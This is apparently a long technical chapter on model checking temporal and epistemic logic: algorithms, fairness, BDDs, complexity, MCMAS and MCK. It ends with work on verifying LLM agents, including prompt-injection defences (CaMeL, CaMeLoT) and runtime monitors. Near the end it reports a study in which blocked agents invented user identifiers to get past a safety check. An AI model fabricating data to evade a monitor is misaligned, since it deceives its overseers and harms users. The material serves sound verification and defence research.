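Every state that the E[φ U ψ] loop adds has a finite path through φ-states to a ψ-state. Every state that remains after the EG loop has a successor that also remains, so a path can continue through these states forever. Both loops end because the model is finite. Logicians write the result of the first loop as μZ. ψ ∨ (φ ∧ EX Z), the smallest set Z that equals the expression after the dot, and the result of the second as νZ. φ ∧ EX Z, the largest set Z that equals its expression.

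The other temporal operators reduce to these three by negation, for example AF φ to ¬EG ¬φ. A[φ U ψ] fails if there is a path on which ψ never occurs, or a path that reaches a state where φ and ψ are both false before ψ has occurred. It is therefore equivalent to ¬(EG ¬ψ ∨ E[¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)]).

For K_i φ, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Find the reachable states where φ is false.
2. Add every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them.
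3. Take the complement within the reachable states.

For "everyone in Γ knows φ", step 2 adds the states that at least one member cannot distinguish from a violating state. For distributed knowledge, it adds only those that no member can distinguish from the same violating state. For common knowledge, it repeats the "everyone knows" computation until there are no new states to add. In the bit transmission protocol, this loop follows the chain that refuted common knowledge of bit 0, starting at the situation with bit 1 and reaching the one with an acknowledgement three rounds later.

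### Finding fair paths

Under fairness, the ordinary EG loop no longer works, because the path it finds may neglect one of the fairness sets F_1, …, F_n. One solution uses strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a set of states that can all reach one another and to which no further state can be added. The algorithm for fair EG φ has four steps:

1. Delete every state where φ is false.
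2. Divide the remaining graph into strongly connected components, and discard any single state without an arrow to itself.
3. Keep the components that contain at least one state from every fairness set.
4. Add all states from which a path in the remaining graph leads to one of these components.

This works because the states that a path visits infinitely often can all reach one another, so they lie in a single component. Conversely, if a component contains a state from every fairness set, a path inside it can keep visiting all of these sets forever.

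Finding components usually means visiting states one by one, which is impractical in very large models. Emerson and Lei's fixpoint formula instead works with whole sets of states:

νZ. φ ∧ ⋀_k EX E[φ U (Z ∧ F_k)]

The computation starts with Z as the set of all φ-states. In each round, a state stays in Z only if, for every k, one or more steps through φ-states lead from it to a state in both Z and F_k. The loop stops when a round removes no states. From any remaining state, a path can then go to a remaining state in F_1, from there to one in F_2, and so on, repeating the list forever. If a fair path of φ-states starts at a state, that state passes the test in every round, so the loop never removes it.

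The EX is needed because the current state can satisfy E[… U …]. Without it, a state in F_k would count as its own next visit to F_k, even if the path could never return there.

With φ set to true, the formula gives the set of fair states, "fair" for short. The remaining operators then need only small changes:

- Fair EX φ is the ordinary EX (φ ∧ fair).
- Fair E[φ U ψ] is the ordinary E[φ U (ψ ∧ fair)].
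- For K_i φ, step 1 collects only fair states where φ is false.

In the earlier pump model, the state where the tank overflows is not fair. The algorithm therefore has no state to start from when it computes EF ¬p, and it does not find the accident.

### A run on five states

A smaller version of the bit transmission protocol is enough to run the algorithm by hand. Suppose the bit is always 0, and in every round the line either delivers both ways or delivers nothing. With the environment's record of the last round, there are five reachable states:

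| State | What has arrived | Last round | Next state if the line works | Next state if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | nothing | line failed | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | the bit | line worked | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | the bit | line failed | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | the bit and the acknowledgement | line worked | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | the bit and the acknowledgement | line failed | 4 | 5 |

The formula to check is AF K_Sender recbit, "the Sender eventually knows that the bit has arrived". The innermost part, recbit, is true in {2, 3, 4, 5}.

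For K_Sender recbit, state 1 is the only state that violates recbit. The Sender has no acknowledgement in states 1, 2 and 3, so it cannot distinguish them, and step 2 gives {1, 2, 3}. The complement, {4, 5}, is the set of states in which the Sender knows recbit.

AF K_Sender recbit is equivalent to ¬EG ¬K_Sender recbit, so the checker next looks for paths that stay in {1, 2, 3} forever. Without fairness, the EG loop removes none of these states, because state 1 has an arrow to itself, 2 has one to 3, and 3 has one to itself. AF K_Sender recbit is therefore false in the initial state.

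Now add the fairness condition that the line works infinitely often, F = {2, 4}. The Emerson–Lei loop starts again with {1, 2, 3}:

| Round | Z | Z ∧ F | States that can reach Z ∧ F through {1, 2, 3} | States with an arrow into these | New Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | {2} | {1, 2} | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | {1} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

No fair path stays in {1, 2, 3}, so AF K_Sender recbit is true in every state. Checking the components gives the same result, because states 1 and 3 each have an arrow to themselves but are not in F, and no path returns to state 2, which is in F.

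The model checker finds the fair states by running the loop on all five states. Each state has an arrow to state 2 or 4, so the loop removes none of them. Every state is therefore fair, and the set computed for K_Sender recbit needs no correction.

### Models too large to list

Symbolic model checkers describe a state by a row of bits, and a set of states by a Boolean formula that is true of exactly the rows in the set. They store this formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD). A full decision tree for a ∨ (b ∧ c) tests a, b and c in turn, with seven tests and eight leaves in total. Merging equal parts and dropping tests that make no difference reduces it to three tests and two leaves. If a is true, the formula is true; otherwise the diagram tests b, and then c only if b is true. With a fixed order of tests, equal sets always have the same diagram, so the tool can easily detect when the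 set computed by a loop has stopped changing. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, a good order can speed up operations by orders of magnitude.

BDDs also make the knowledge step simple. MCMAS takes the diagram for the violating states, removes every variable that does not belong to agent i's local state, and intersects the result with the reachable states. It does not need to build a diagram for the relation ∼_i. Lomuscio and Penczek put the usual limit for BDD-based tools at around 10¹² reachable states, depending on the example.

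Bounded model checking instead searches for short paths with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a propositional formula true. Two trains and their controller need five bits per state, so a path of ten steps needs eleven copies of these bits, or 55 variables. The tool writes a formula requiring the first copy to be an initial state, each later copy to follow from the one before, and some copy to have both trains in the tunnel. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe an accident. If there are none, no accident can happen within ten steps, and the tool tries a longer path. Finding no path proves that none exists only if the bound is large enough to cover the whole model. To refute K_i φ at a state, the solver must find another path from an initial state to one where φ is false and agent i's bits are the same as in the state being checked. Lomuscio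 and Penczek report that their SAT-based tool VerICS handles 10⁶ to 10⁵⁰ states, with paths of roughly 10 to 40 steps.

Tools can also avoid exploring every order of independent actions. For n trains in the interleaved model, Lomuscio and Penczek report that this reduction leaves 3 + 4(n − 1) states, while the full model grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ⁺¹. With ten trains, the reduced model has 39 states and the full one more than 2,000. The reduction preserves the truth only of formulas without the next-step operator. It also requires care with actions that change an agent's local state if the formula mentions what that agent knows. For the dining cryptographers, it barely helped with CTLK formulas.

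### Complexity

The time and memory needed for model checking depend on how the designer supplies the model. An explicit model lists every state and every arrow. Tools usually read a program instead, and a program with only 40 Boolean variables can describe about 10¹² states.

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla showed that checking a CTL formula on an explicit model takes time proportional to the formula's length times the total number of states and arrows. With n fairness sets, the bound is n times as large. The problem remains polynomial when knowledge operators are added, provided that an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state. Kong and Lomuscio (2017) report in *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL∗K Specifications* that this problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

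Lomuscio and Raimondi proved in 2006 that model checking CTLK is PSPACE-complete when the model is described by a program. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. Model checking plain CTL on programs is already this hard, because even deciding whether a program can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete.

CTL∗K adds knowledge operators to CTL∗, in which one path quantifier can govern several temporal operators. Kong and Lomuscio reduce checking its formulas to the fair-path problem. They first compute the states that satisfy each inner part beginning with a path quantifier or a knowledge operator, and replace that part with a new atomic proposition. This leaves a linear-time formula after each E. For example, "some path resets infinitely often", which CTL cannot express, becomes EG true with "reset" as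 a fairness set. In general, they also add variables to track what the path must still fulfil, and fairness sets to rule out paths that postpone it forever. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula.

Model checking is much harder when agents have perfect recall. With nested knowledge operators, the algorithm has to track what one agent considers possible about what another considers possible, and each level of nesting can add another exponential. Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov studied this case for linear-time temporal logic in 1999. They found that with "until" but without common knowledge, the problem has non-elementary complexity, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

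| Logic | Model | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | explicit | length of formula × (states + arrows) | Clarke and colleagues |
| CTL with n fairness sets | explicit | n times the above | Clarke and colleagues |
| CTLK, current local state | explicit | P-complete | Kong and Lomuscio |
| CTLK, current local state | program | PSPACE-complete | Lomuscio and Raimondi |
| CTL∗K, current local state | explicit | PSPACE-complete | Kong and Lomuscio |
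| linear time with "until" and knowledge, perfect recall | explicit | non-elementary | van der Meyden and Shilov |
| the same with common knowledge | explicit | undecidable | van der Meyden and Shilov |

The time to check a CTL formula is linear in the size of the model, but adding one Boolean variable to a program can double the number of states, and with it the running time. Model checkers using BDDs can sometimes avoid this worst case by exploiting regularities in the model.

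### MCMAS and MCK

An input file for MCMAS describes each agent by its variables, actions, protocol and transition rules, much like the definition of an interpreted system. The file then names the atomic propositions and initial states. The user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, includes the bit transmission protocol, whose fairness condition and formulas look like this:

```
Fairness
  envworks;   -- the line has just delivered both ways
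end Fairness

Formulae
  -- the Sender eventually knows that the Receiver knows the bit
  AF K(Sender, K(Receiver,bit0) or K(Receiver,bit1));
  -- it knows this whenever it has an acknowledgement
  AG (recack -> K(Sender, K(Receiver,bit0) or K(Receiver,bit1)));
end Formulae
```

MCMAS reports both formulas as true. Without the fairness condition, only the AG formula remains true.

Some features of the input language can change the model without the designer noticing. By default, MCMAS applies only one transition rule per agent in each step. If an agent has separate rules for three variables, only one variable changes at a time, and one expected next state becomes three. The setting *SingleAssignment* lets all three change together. The manual gives a small system in which an EF formula is true under the default and false under this setting. MCMAS also cuts off integers that exceed their declared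 range, and the option *-a* checks for such overflows. Its EG algorithm relies on every state having a successor, and the option *-k* checks for states without one.

According to the MCMAS manual, the option *-uniform* by default restricts all agents, including opponents, to uniform strategies, while *-ufgroup* restricts only a named group. The option *-atlk* can evaluate strategies under fairness, with either full or partial observation.

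MCK was the first BDD-based model checker for time and knowledge, according to Lomuscio and colleagues. The two tools overlap but suit different requirements:

| | MCMAS 1.2.2 | MCK |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | CTL | CTL∗ |
| Basis of knowledge | current local state | current observation, observation plus clock, or perfect recall |
| Strategies | ATL | none |
| Probability | none | probabilistic knowledge |
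| Explanation of failures | branching counterexamples | debugging game |

MCK supports perfect recall only in a limited form, for a single agent, but that makes it the natural choice for a secrecy requirement against one opponent who remembers everything. MCMAS is the natural choice for a requirement that an operator can stop a machine. Kong and Lomuscio's MCMAS∗ extends MCMAS to CTL∗K, but an agent's knowledge still depends on its current local state.

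### Published timings

Lomuscio and colleagues published their measurements in 2015, using an AMD Phenom 9600B processor at 2.3 GHz with 8 GB of memory. One test generalizes the muddy children puzzle to many children and checks that a muddy child who claims to know really does know. They tried four ways of ordering the BDD variables:

| Children | BDD variables | Default order | Fastest order | Slowest order |
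|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 111 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 40 | 213 | 6.6 s | 6.6 s | 11.5 s |
| 60 | 313 | 39.6 s | 39.6 s | 97.7 s |
| 80 | 415 | 144 s | 144 s | 192 s |
| 100 | 515 | 432 s | 385 s | 736 s |
| 120 | 615 | 1,037 s | 784 s | 1,037 s |

With 100 children, there are about 10³⁰ ways to distribute the mud, so no tool could examine them one at a time. As the number of children rises from 20 to 120, the number of distributions grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but the running time grows only by a factor of about 2,000.

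Other puzzles compress less well. In one such puzzle, a warden questions one randomly chosen prisoner a day in a room with a lamp, which the prisoner may switch on or off. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room. The puzzle has 100 prisoners, but checking a solution for only 25 took at least 6,083 seconds (about 1 hour 41 minutes).

Lomuscio and colleagues also compared MCMAS with MCK and with MCTK, a tool built on the widely used model checker NuSMV. Each had to verify that the dining cryptographers protocol keeps the payer's identity secret from cryptographer 1:

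| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCTK | MCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 1.4 s |
| 10 | 0.09 s | 0.13 s | 75 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 34.8 s | 13 h 19 min |
| 30 | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | over 24 h |
| 50 | 13.4 s | 72.4 s | over 24 h |
| 60 | 14.2 s | over 24 h | over 24 h |

MCTK needed more time for 20 cryptographers than for 30, so a single BDD timing says little about the next size.

Kong and Lomuscio repeated the comparison in 2017 with MCMAS∗ and MCK 1.1, on virtual machines with two 2.7 GHz processors and 16 GB of memory. The formula now required that, if cryptographer 0 has not paid, he eventually learns whether someone else has, without learning who. For five cryptographers, MCMAS∗ took 0.11 seconds and MCK took 241 seconds. MCK crashed for six or more cryptographers, whereas MCMAS∗ verified the formula for 50 cryptographers in 552 seconds, in a model with about 2 × 10³² reachable states.

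They also compared the older CTLK algorithm with the new one for CTL∗K on a safety formula. For 25 cryptographers, building the model by computing its reachable states took 38 seconds. Checking the formula, including its knowledge operators, then took only 0.8 seconds with the CTLK algorithm and 3 seconds with the new one.

Developers of MCMAS carried out both comparisons with MCK, using variants of the same protocol and basing knowledge on the current local state. The results are good evidence that MCMAS scales better on this protocol, but weaker evidence about other designs. Neither comparison tested the kinds of memory that only MCK supports.

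### Why counterexamples branch

A single path is enough to refute AG p or AF p. Refuting K_i φ at a state takes a second state, where agent i has the same local state but φ is false, because φ may be true at the first. The user also needs a path from an initial state to the second state, because an unreachable state would not count.

*Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice picks a number from 10 to 100, and Bob may ask three times whether it is divisible by a number of his choice. The requirement is that Bob eventually knows whether Alice's number is prime:

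AF (K_Bob prime ∨ K_Bob ¬prime)

In the counterexample, Alice has picked 19, and Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5. A plain trace would show only three questions, each answered with no. To show that Bob still doesn't know, the counterexample needs two further states at each point along the path, one with a prime number and one with a number that is not prime. After the last answer, for instance, 19 and 49 are both possible. Each of these states also needs its own path from an initial state:

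```
19, no questions ──→ 19, not by 2 ──→ 19, not by 2 or 3 ──→ 19, not by 2, 3 or 5

┆

┆  Bob cannot distinguish these

┆
49, no questions ──→ 49, not by 2 ──→ 49, not by 2 or 3 ──→ 49, not by 2, 3 or 5
```

The diagram shows only the branch at the end of the path. The full tree has similar branches at the earlier states.

To generate such trees, the paper extends NuSMV by treating knowledge as another kind of arrow. Each agent gets arrows between the states it cannot distinguish, and reversed time arrows lead back to an initial state. Nesting knowledge operators makes the trees grow quickly. The counterexample for a dining cryptographers formula has 75 nodes with three nested levels of "knows whether", and would have 195 with eight. In the worst case, the size is exponential in the length of the formula, so the paper suggests letting the user expand one branch at a time, much as in MCK's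 debugging game.

A violation of secrecy is harder to explain than a lack of knowledge. If AG ¬K_i secret fails, the counterexample can give a path to a state where agent i knows the secret. But to prove that the agent knows it, the counterexample would also have to show that the secret is true in every reachable state where i has the same local state. A large model may have too many of these states to display. The extended NuSMV doesn't expand such universal claims and only marks the state with the formula, so the designer has to work out which of the agent's observations ruled out the alternatives.

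## What was found when real designs were specified this way

Developers usually measure the speed of model checkers on puzzles with known answers, such as the dining cryptographers. To check a real design, someone must first obtain a model of it, which can introduce mistakes. Researchers have checked knowledge formulas on security protocols and on an underwater vehicle, and since 2025 they have written CTL requirements for systems built on language models.

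### Security protocols and an underwater vehicle

Authentication and secrecy are claims about who knows what. In *Automatic verification of temporal-epistemic properties of cryptographic protocols* (2009), Ioana Boureanu, Mika Cohen and Alessio Lomuscio describe a compiler for checking such claims. It translates a cryptographic protocol written in the specification language CAPSL into an interpreted system for MCMAS, and the protocol's goals into formulas about time and knowledge. They tried it on protocols from public collections and found flaws that were already known.

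The best-known flaw of this kind is in the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with his public key. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she sends his number back, encrypted for him. In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that if Alice starts a run with a dishonest partner, Mallory, he can impersonate her to Bob. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and passes Bob's reply on to her. She decrypts the reply and sends Bob's number to Mallory, who uses it to complete the run with Bob in her name.

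Let done mean that Bob has finished a run that appears to be with Alice. Two requirements fail:

- AG (done → K_Bob started), where started means that Alice has begun a run with Bob. Bob's local state is the same after the attack as after an honest run, so he doesn't know this even when it is true.
- AG (done → ¬K_Mallory number), where number gives the value of Bob's random number.

A finite sequence of messages is enough to refute either formula, so neither needs a fairness condition. MCMAS can check only a finite model with a limited number of protocol runs, so a pass doesn't rule out attacks that need more runs.

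In 2011, Ezekiel, Lomuscio, Molnar, Veres and Pebody published *Verifying Fault Tolerance and Self-Diagnosability of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, a study of Autosub6000, which explores the deep ocean. They started from the vehicle's existing engineering model in Simulink, a program for simulating physical systems. A compiler replaced the model's continuous quantities with a finite number of values, and faults were then injected automatically into the result for MCMAS to analyse.

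Fault tolerance here means that the vehicle can still function under degraded conditions, so the requirements have to hold in the model with faults. Self-diagnosability means that whenever a fault occurs, the vehicle eventually knows about it. In CTLK this is written AG (fault → AF K_vehicle fault), like the diagnosability requirement for satellites.

Compiling the engineers' own model avoids many transcription errors, but the result still depends on the list of faults. In the model, the vehicle "knows" that no unlisted fault has happened.

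### Thirty requirements for a host agent

An agent is a program that uses a language model's output to choose actions, such as sending an email or calling another program (a "tool"). *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a system in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents or tools. In the paper's example, a user wants to invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment.

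They define 16 properties for the host and 14 for the life of a sub-task, which moves through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". In shortened notation, representative ones are:

| Their category | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| liveness | every request eventually gets a response | AG (request → AF response) |
| safety | the host invokes only validated agents and tools | AG (invoke → validated) |
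| safety | a sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete | AG (invoke_2 → completed_1) |
| safety | a sub-task that ends in "error" stays there | AG (error → AX error) |
| fairness | every call to another agent eventually gets a reply | AG (call → AF reply) |
| reachability | it is always possible to reach a response | EF response |

Allegrini and colleagues do not report running a model checker or testing a running system. In their case study, they match the properties to four points where an attacker might interfere, and they leave deriving models from code to future work. They also assume that the module that validates outside agents works correctly, so the second formula in the table guarantees only that the host consults the module's result.

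Even a small hand-written model might have been useful, because some of the properties conflict. Suppose the agent that gathers market data fails, all retries and fallbacks fail too, and its sub-task ends in "error". The risk calculation depends on that sub-task, so it can never start. Another property allows the host to respond only after it has invoked every sub-task, so the host can never respond, although the liveness property requires a response. The host could avoid this by making a new plan without the failed step, which the framework allows but none of the 30 properties requires. A model checker could have returned this sequence as a counterexample.

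The reachability property would not reveal the problem. It is described as "always possible", which means AG EF response, but the formula is only EF response, which can hold even if the host later gets stuck.

A knowledge operator could also be useful for the dependency property. The host cannot see whether another agent has finished, so it acts on its own record, which may be wrong. If the host's local state determines when it invokes sub-task 2, the property is equivalent to AG (invoke_2 → K_host completed_1). A model with lost or false completion messages would show whether the host's record justifies the invocation.

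### Fairness as an assumption and as a demand

Allegrini and colleagues list AG (call → AF reply) among the properties the system should have, but they also call it an assumption. A model checker tests whether a property holds but takes an assumption as given.

If the formula is treated as a requirement, the checker looks for a path on which a call never gets a reply. Such a path exists if the other agent can stay silent. The designer can still meet the requirement with a timeout, which Allegrini and colleagues mention as an acceptable end to a call. The host then records a failure when no reply comes, so "reply" in the formula must include failures, and the guarantee comes from the host's own program.

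When used as an assumption, the formula removes the paths on which a call stays unanswered. In MCMAS, the designer could write it as the condition that infinitely often no call is pending. The checker can then use it to prove that every user gets a response. But checking AG (call → AF reply) under the same condition would prove nothing, because the condition already excludes every counterexample.

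The assumption that the agents on the other end always answer is hard to justify here, because they may belong to someone else and Allegrini and colleagues treat them as potentially untrusted. If an agent in the model can crash permanently and its call then stays pending, the assumption is also unrealizable, and the safety checks would miss any harm from the crash, such as a half-finished payment.

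Even with a timeout, a sub-task can alternate between "failed" and "in progress" forever if the host may retry it without limit. This violates the requirement that every sub-task eventually ends. A fixed maximum number of retries solves this without a fairness condition.

### Checking a plan before it runs

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a model checker on a language model's output. Their tool extends CaMeL, a defence by Google DeepMind against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email.

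CaMeL uses two language models. One turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call any tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the call is allowed with that data.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. It turns the plan into a finite graph whose states are points in the program. Each state is labeled with facts such as "the plan is now calling this tool", "it has called that tool before" and "this argument comes from an untrusted source". The model checker nuXmv evaluates CTL formulas on this graph. If a formula fails, CaMeLoT translates the counterexample into plain language and prompts the language model to repair the plan.

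For example, one plan reads messages from a chat channel, has the second language model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. The property AG (send → recipient_trusted) fails at the last step because anyone who can post in the channel could have supplied a false address.

The main test of temporal requirements uses a security operations centre, where analysts respond to alerts about computers that may be compromised. The agent can isolate a computer (a "host") from the network, block an internet address, or open and close an incident ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each violating a different requirement:

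| Requirement | Formula | Caught by simplified CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| confirm the host before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirm_called] | no |
| ask for human approval before a strong action | AG ((isolate ∨ block ∨ disable_account) → approval_requested) | no |
| isolation must occur | AF isolate | no |
| resolve or escalate every ticket | AG (open_ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate)) | no |
| no isolation immediately after a scan | AG (scan → AX ¬isolate) | no |
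| open a ticket before a strong action | AG ((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) → ticket_opened) | no |
| do not block an address from an untrusted source | AG (block → ¬address_tainted) | yes |

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans. The comparison with CaMeL is less informative because Nikolaou and colleagues used a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only untrusted data, and they chose requirements they expected it to miss. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, sometimes after being asked, for example, to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four cases.

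The formula for host isolation is weaker than its description. The motivating policy requires approval before a host is isolated, but the formula requires only that the plan has *requested* approval. The published safe plan requests approval and then isolates the host without checking the answer, so it satisfies all seven formulas even though it would isolate the host if the human said no. CaMeLoT treats tool calls as black boxes, so its model has no state for "approval refused". Adding a branch for each answer and requiring approval_granted before isolation would expose the problem.

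AF isolate also suits only some requests, so it would be wrong as a general policy for analysts. If a plan first investigates the alert and isolates the host only when the threat is real, the formula fails on the false-alarm branch.

### Loops without a fairness condition

CaMeLoT's graph represents a loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, so the graph contains a path that loops forever, even though CaMeL's restricted Python excludes arbitrary while-loops. Suppose a plan opens a ticket, scans a list of attachments in a loop and then resolves the ticket. The ticket stays open on the endless path, so AG (open_ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate)) fails and CaMeLoT rejects a sound plan.

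A suitable fairness condition would require the plan to be outside the loop infinitely often. This condition is realizable because the plan can always leave the loop and finish. It is also easy to justify when the loop runs through a finite list. Nikolaou and colleagues state no fairness condition, though they acknowledge that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans. The safe plan in the security test is a straight sequence of eight tool calls, so the test does not show how often loops cause safe plans to be blocked.

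### Agreement with CaMeL, and requirements taken from the request

To see how much of CaMeL's own checking could happen before a plan starts, Nikolaou and colleagues translated its policies into CTL as far as possible. Of 28 security policies, 22 could be fully covered. Others depend on facts that only become available while the plan runs. They then ran both systems on the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workplaces, banking and travel services:

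| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| the plan passed both systems | 42 |
| both systems blocked the plan | 17 |
| the plan passed only CaMeLoT | 9 |
| the plan passed only CaMeL | 7 |
| the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system | 22 |

Excluding the last row, the systems agreed on 59 of 75 plans. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL used information from the run itself, such as who may read a file, to block plans. The test included no prompt injections, so it measures how the systems handle ordinary requests, not how many attacks they stop. CaMeLoT's repair step was switched off except for unsupported code, so some plans it blocked might have passed after a correction.

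Security policies don't ensure that a plan does what the user asked. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore had a language model extract requirements from the request as well. The model fills in templates, such as "a requires eventual b", and ordinary code compiles them into CTL formulas. For 85 of the 97 tasks, the extracted set of required actions exactly matched the known solution. In 20 further cases with hand-written plans, the extracted formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every incorrect one.

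One of these requests asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The resulting formula is AG (check → EF change_password). Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear-time logic (LTL) would have been enough for their examples. It is enough for the seven security formulas, but not for this one, because LTL cannot express that an option remains open.

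The graph doesn't record the conditions of if-statements, so the password formula is too easy to satisfy. If a plan changes the password only under a condition that is never true, the graph still contains a branch that leads to the change, and the formula holds even though the agent can never change the password.

### How common CTL and knowledge operators are

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying or enforcing the behaviour of agents built on language models. Thirteen use temporal logic, mostly LTL. The survey attributes CTL to only one, AgentVerify, but elsewhere lists that system's language as LTL. Knowledge operators do not appear among the languages the survey describes.

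These counts are probably too low for CTL. The 38 studies don't include the host-agent framework or CaMeLoT, and when Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten earlier papers that the survey should have included. But the host-agent framework and CaMeLoT don't use knowledge operators either.

Strategic operators are just as rare. In the survey, both studies on verifying multi-agent systems combine everything into a single automaton, and neither uses ATL. Methods for expressing what one agent knows or can enforce have so far mostly been applied to other kinds of system.

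Among tools that check designs before they run, AgentProof gives the most direct evidence of faults. According to Dantas and colleagues, it extracts graphs from agent workflows built with four common frameworks and checks them against policies written as automata. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy that requires a human to approve certain steps. This is one small study, but it shows that even checks simpler than CTLK can find faults.

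### When the model contains a learned component

An interpreted system needs a protocol for every agent. The Sender in the bit transmission protocol gets its protocol from its program. A language model computes its output from its entire input using billions of learned numbers, and nobody can extract a short protocol from them. A diagram in which the host "clarifies the request, then makes a plan" may describe only what its designers hope it will do. The main objection to model checking such systems is that a formula that holds in the diagram may not hold for the agent itself.

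Another language model asked to write the formal description can also get it wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated planning problems into a formal language. Its output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. Newer models may do better, but valid syntax is poor evidence that a description is correct.

One reply is to assume as little as possible about the learned component. AgentVerify treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite machine. In an interpreted system, this means giving the model a protocol that permits every action in every local state. If the rest of the system prevents harm under this protocol, it prevents harm whichever actions the model takes. CaMeLoT similarly leaves the choices at loops and if-statements free.

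The real system is then the model with some paths removed, so the rule for fairness conditions applies here too. It determines which results carry over:

| Requirement that holds in the permissive model | Does it hold in the real system? |
|---|---|
| nothing bad happens: AG ¬bad | yes |
| every request gets a response: AG (request → AF response) | yes, provided the system doesn't simply stop |
| a reset stays possible: AG EF reset | not necessarily |
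| an agent knows of a fault: AG (alarm → K_i fault) | yes |
| an agent never learns a secret: AG ¬K_i secret | not necessarily |

The last row matters for agents that handle private data. Suppose a host reads medical records and in practice calls a cancer specialist only for patients who have cancer. Anyone who sees the call learns the diagnosis. In the permissive model, the host may call the specialist for any patient, so the observer learns nothing and the secrecy formula holds. The check misses the leak because the permissive model leaves out this regularity in the language model's behaviour.

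Permissive models also make most liveness requirements fail, because a component that may do anything may never do anything useful. A fairness condition on its choices would make these requirements hold, but only by assuming the behaviour they are meant to check. The model also covers only the actions its author included. If it represents a user's account number as always genuine, none of the component's choices can produce a made-up one.

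CaMeLoT reduces the gap differently, by checking the program that will run. The language model may have written a poor plan, but the plan doesn't change once it is written. This works only if the agent commits to a complete plan in advance. Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, so there is no complete plan to check.

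### Blocking actions while the agent runs

Runtime enforcement doesn't need a model of the learned component. A monitor checks each proposed action and blocks it if it would break a rule. In supervisory control terms, the language model is part of the plant, and tool calls are events that the supervisor can disable. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime enforcement the most mature approach. One such system, AgentSpec, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions in agents that write code.

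Blocking enforces safety requirements, but it can cause violations of liveness requirements. CaMeLoT may verify that a plan always resolves the ticket it opens, and CaMeL may then stop the plan at a later tool call because of information that was not available during verification. The ticket then stays open, although the formula was true of the plan. To guarantee that the ticket is resolved, a designer would have to include the possible blocks in the graph and specify what happens after each one.

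*The Verifier Tax*, a 2026 study by Tanmay Sah and colleagues described in the survey, found a larger failure of the same kind. The study tested customer-service agents built on two fairly small language models. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the check, and some got stuck retrying.

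Such a system may even be non-blocking in the supervisory control sense, since a permitted way to finish the task can exist at every point, even though the agent doesn't take it. Dantas and colleagues give the numerical finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one benchmark and nobody has replicated it.

Agent-C avoids part of the problem by making the language model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one, which a basic supervisor could not do. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results come from retail and airline tasks with clearly specified rules, and the 100% doesn't show that those rules were right.

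### Probabilities learned from past runs

A third reply is to accept that the language model behaves randomly and estimate how often it behaves in a given way. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" with a bound on probability. For example, a designer can require that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication be less than 0.01. Dantas and colleagues found one such study in their collection, on a system called ProbGuard. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each arrow, from recordings of earlier runs. During a new run, it uses the chain to estimate the risk of a violation and warns if the risk is too high.

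In tests on autonomous driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, with no false alarms. For household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, which may be acceptable for minor hazards such as spilled water but hardly for serious ones such as a gas stove.

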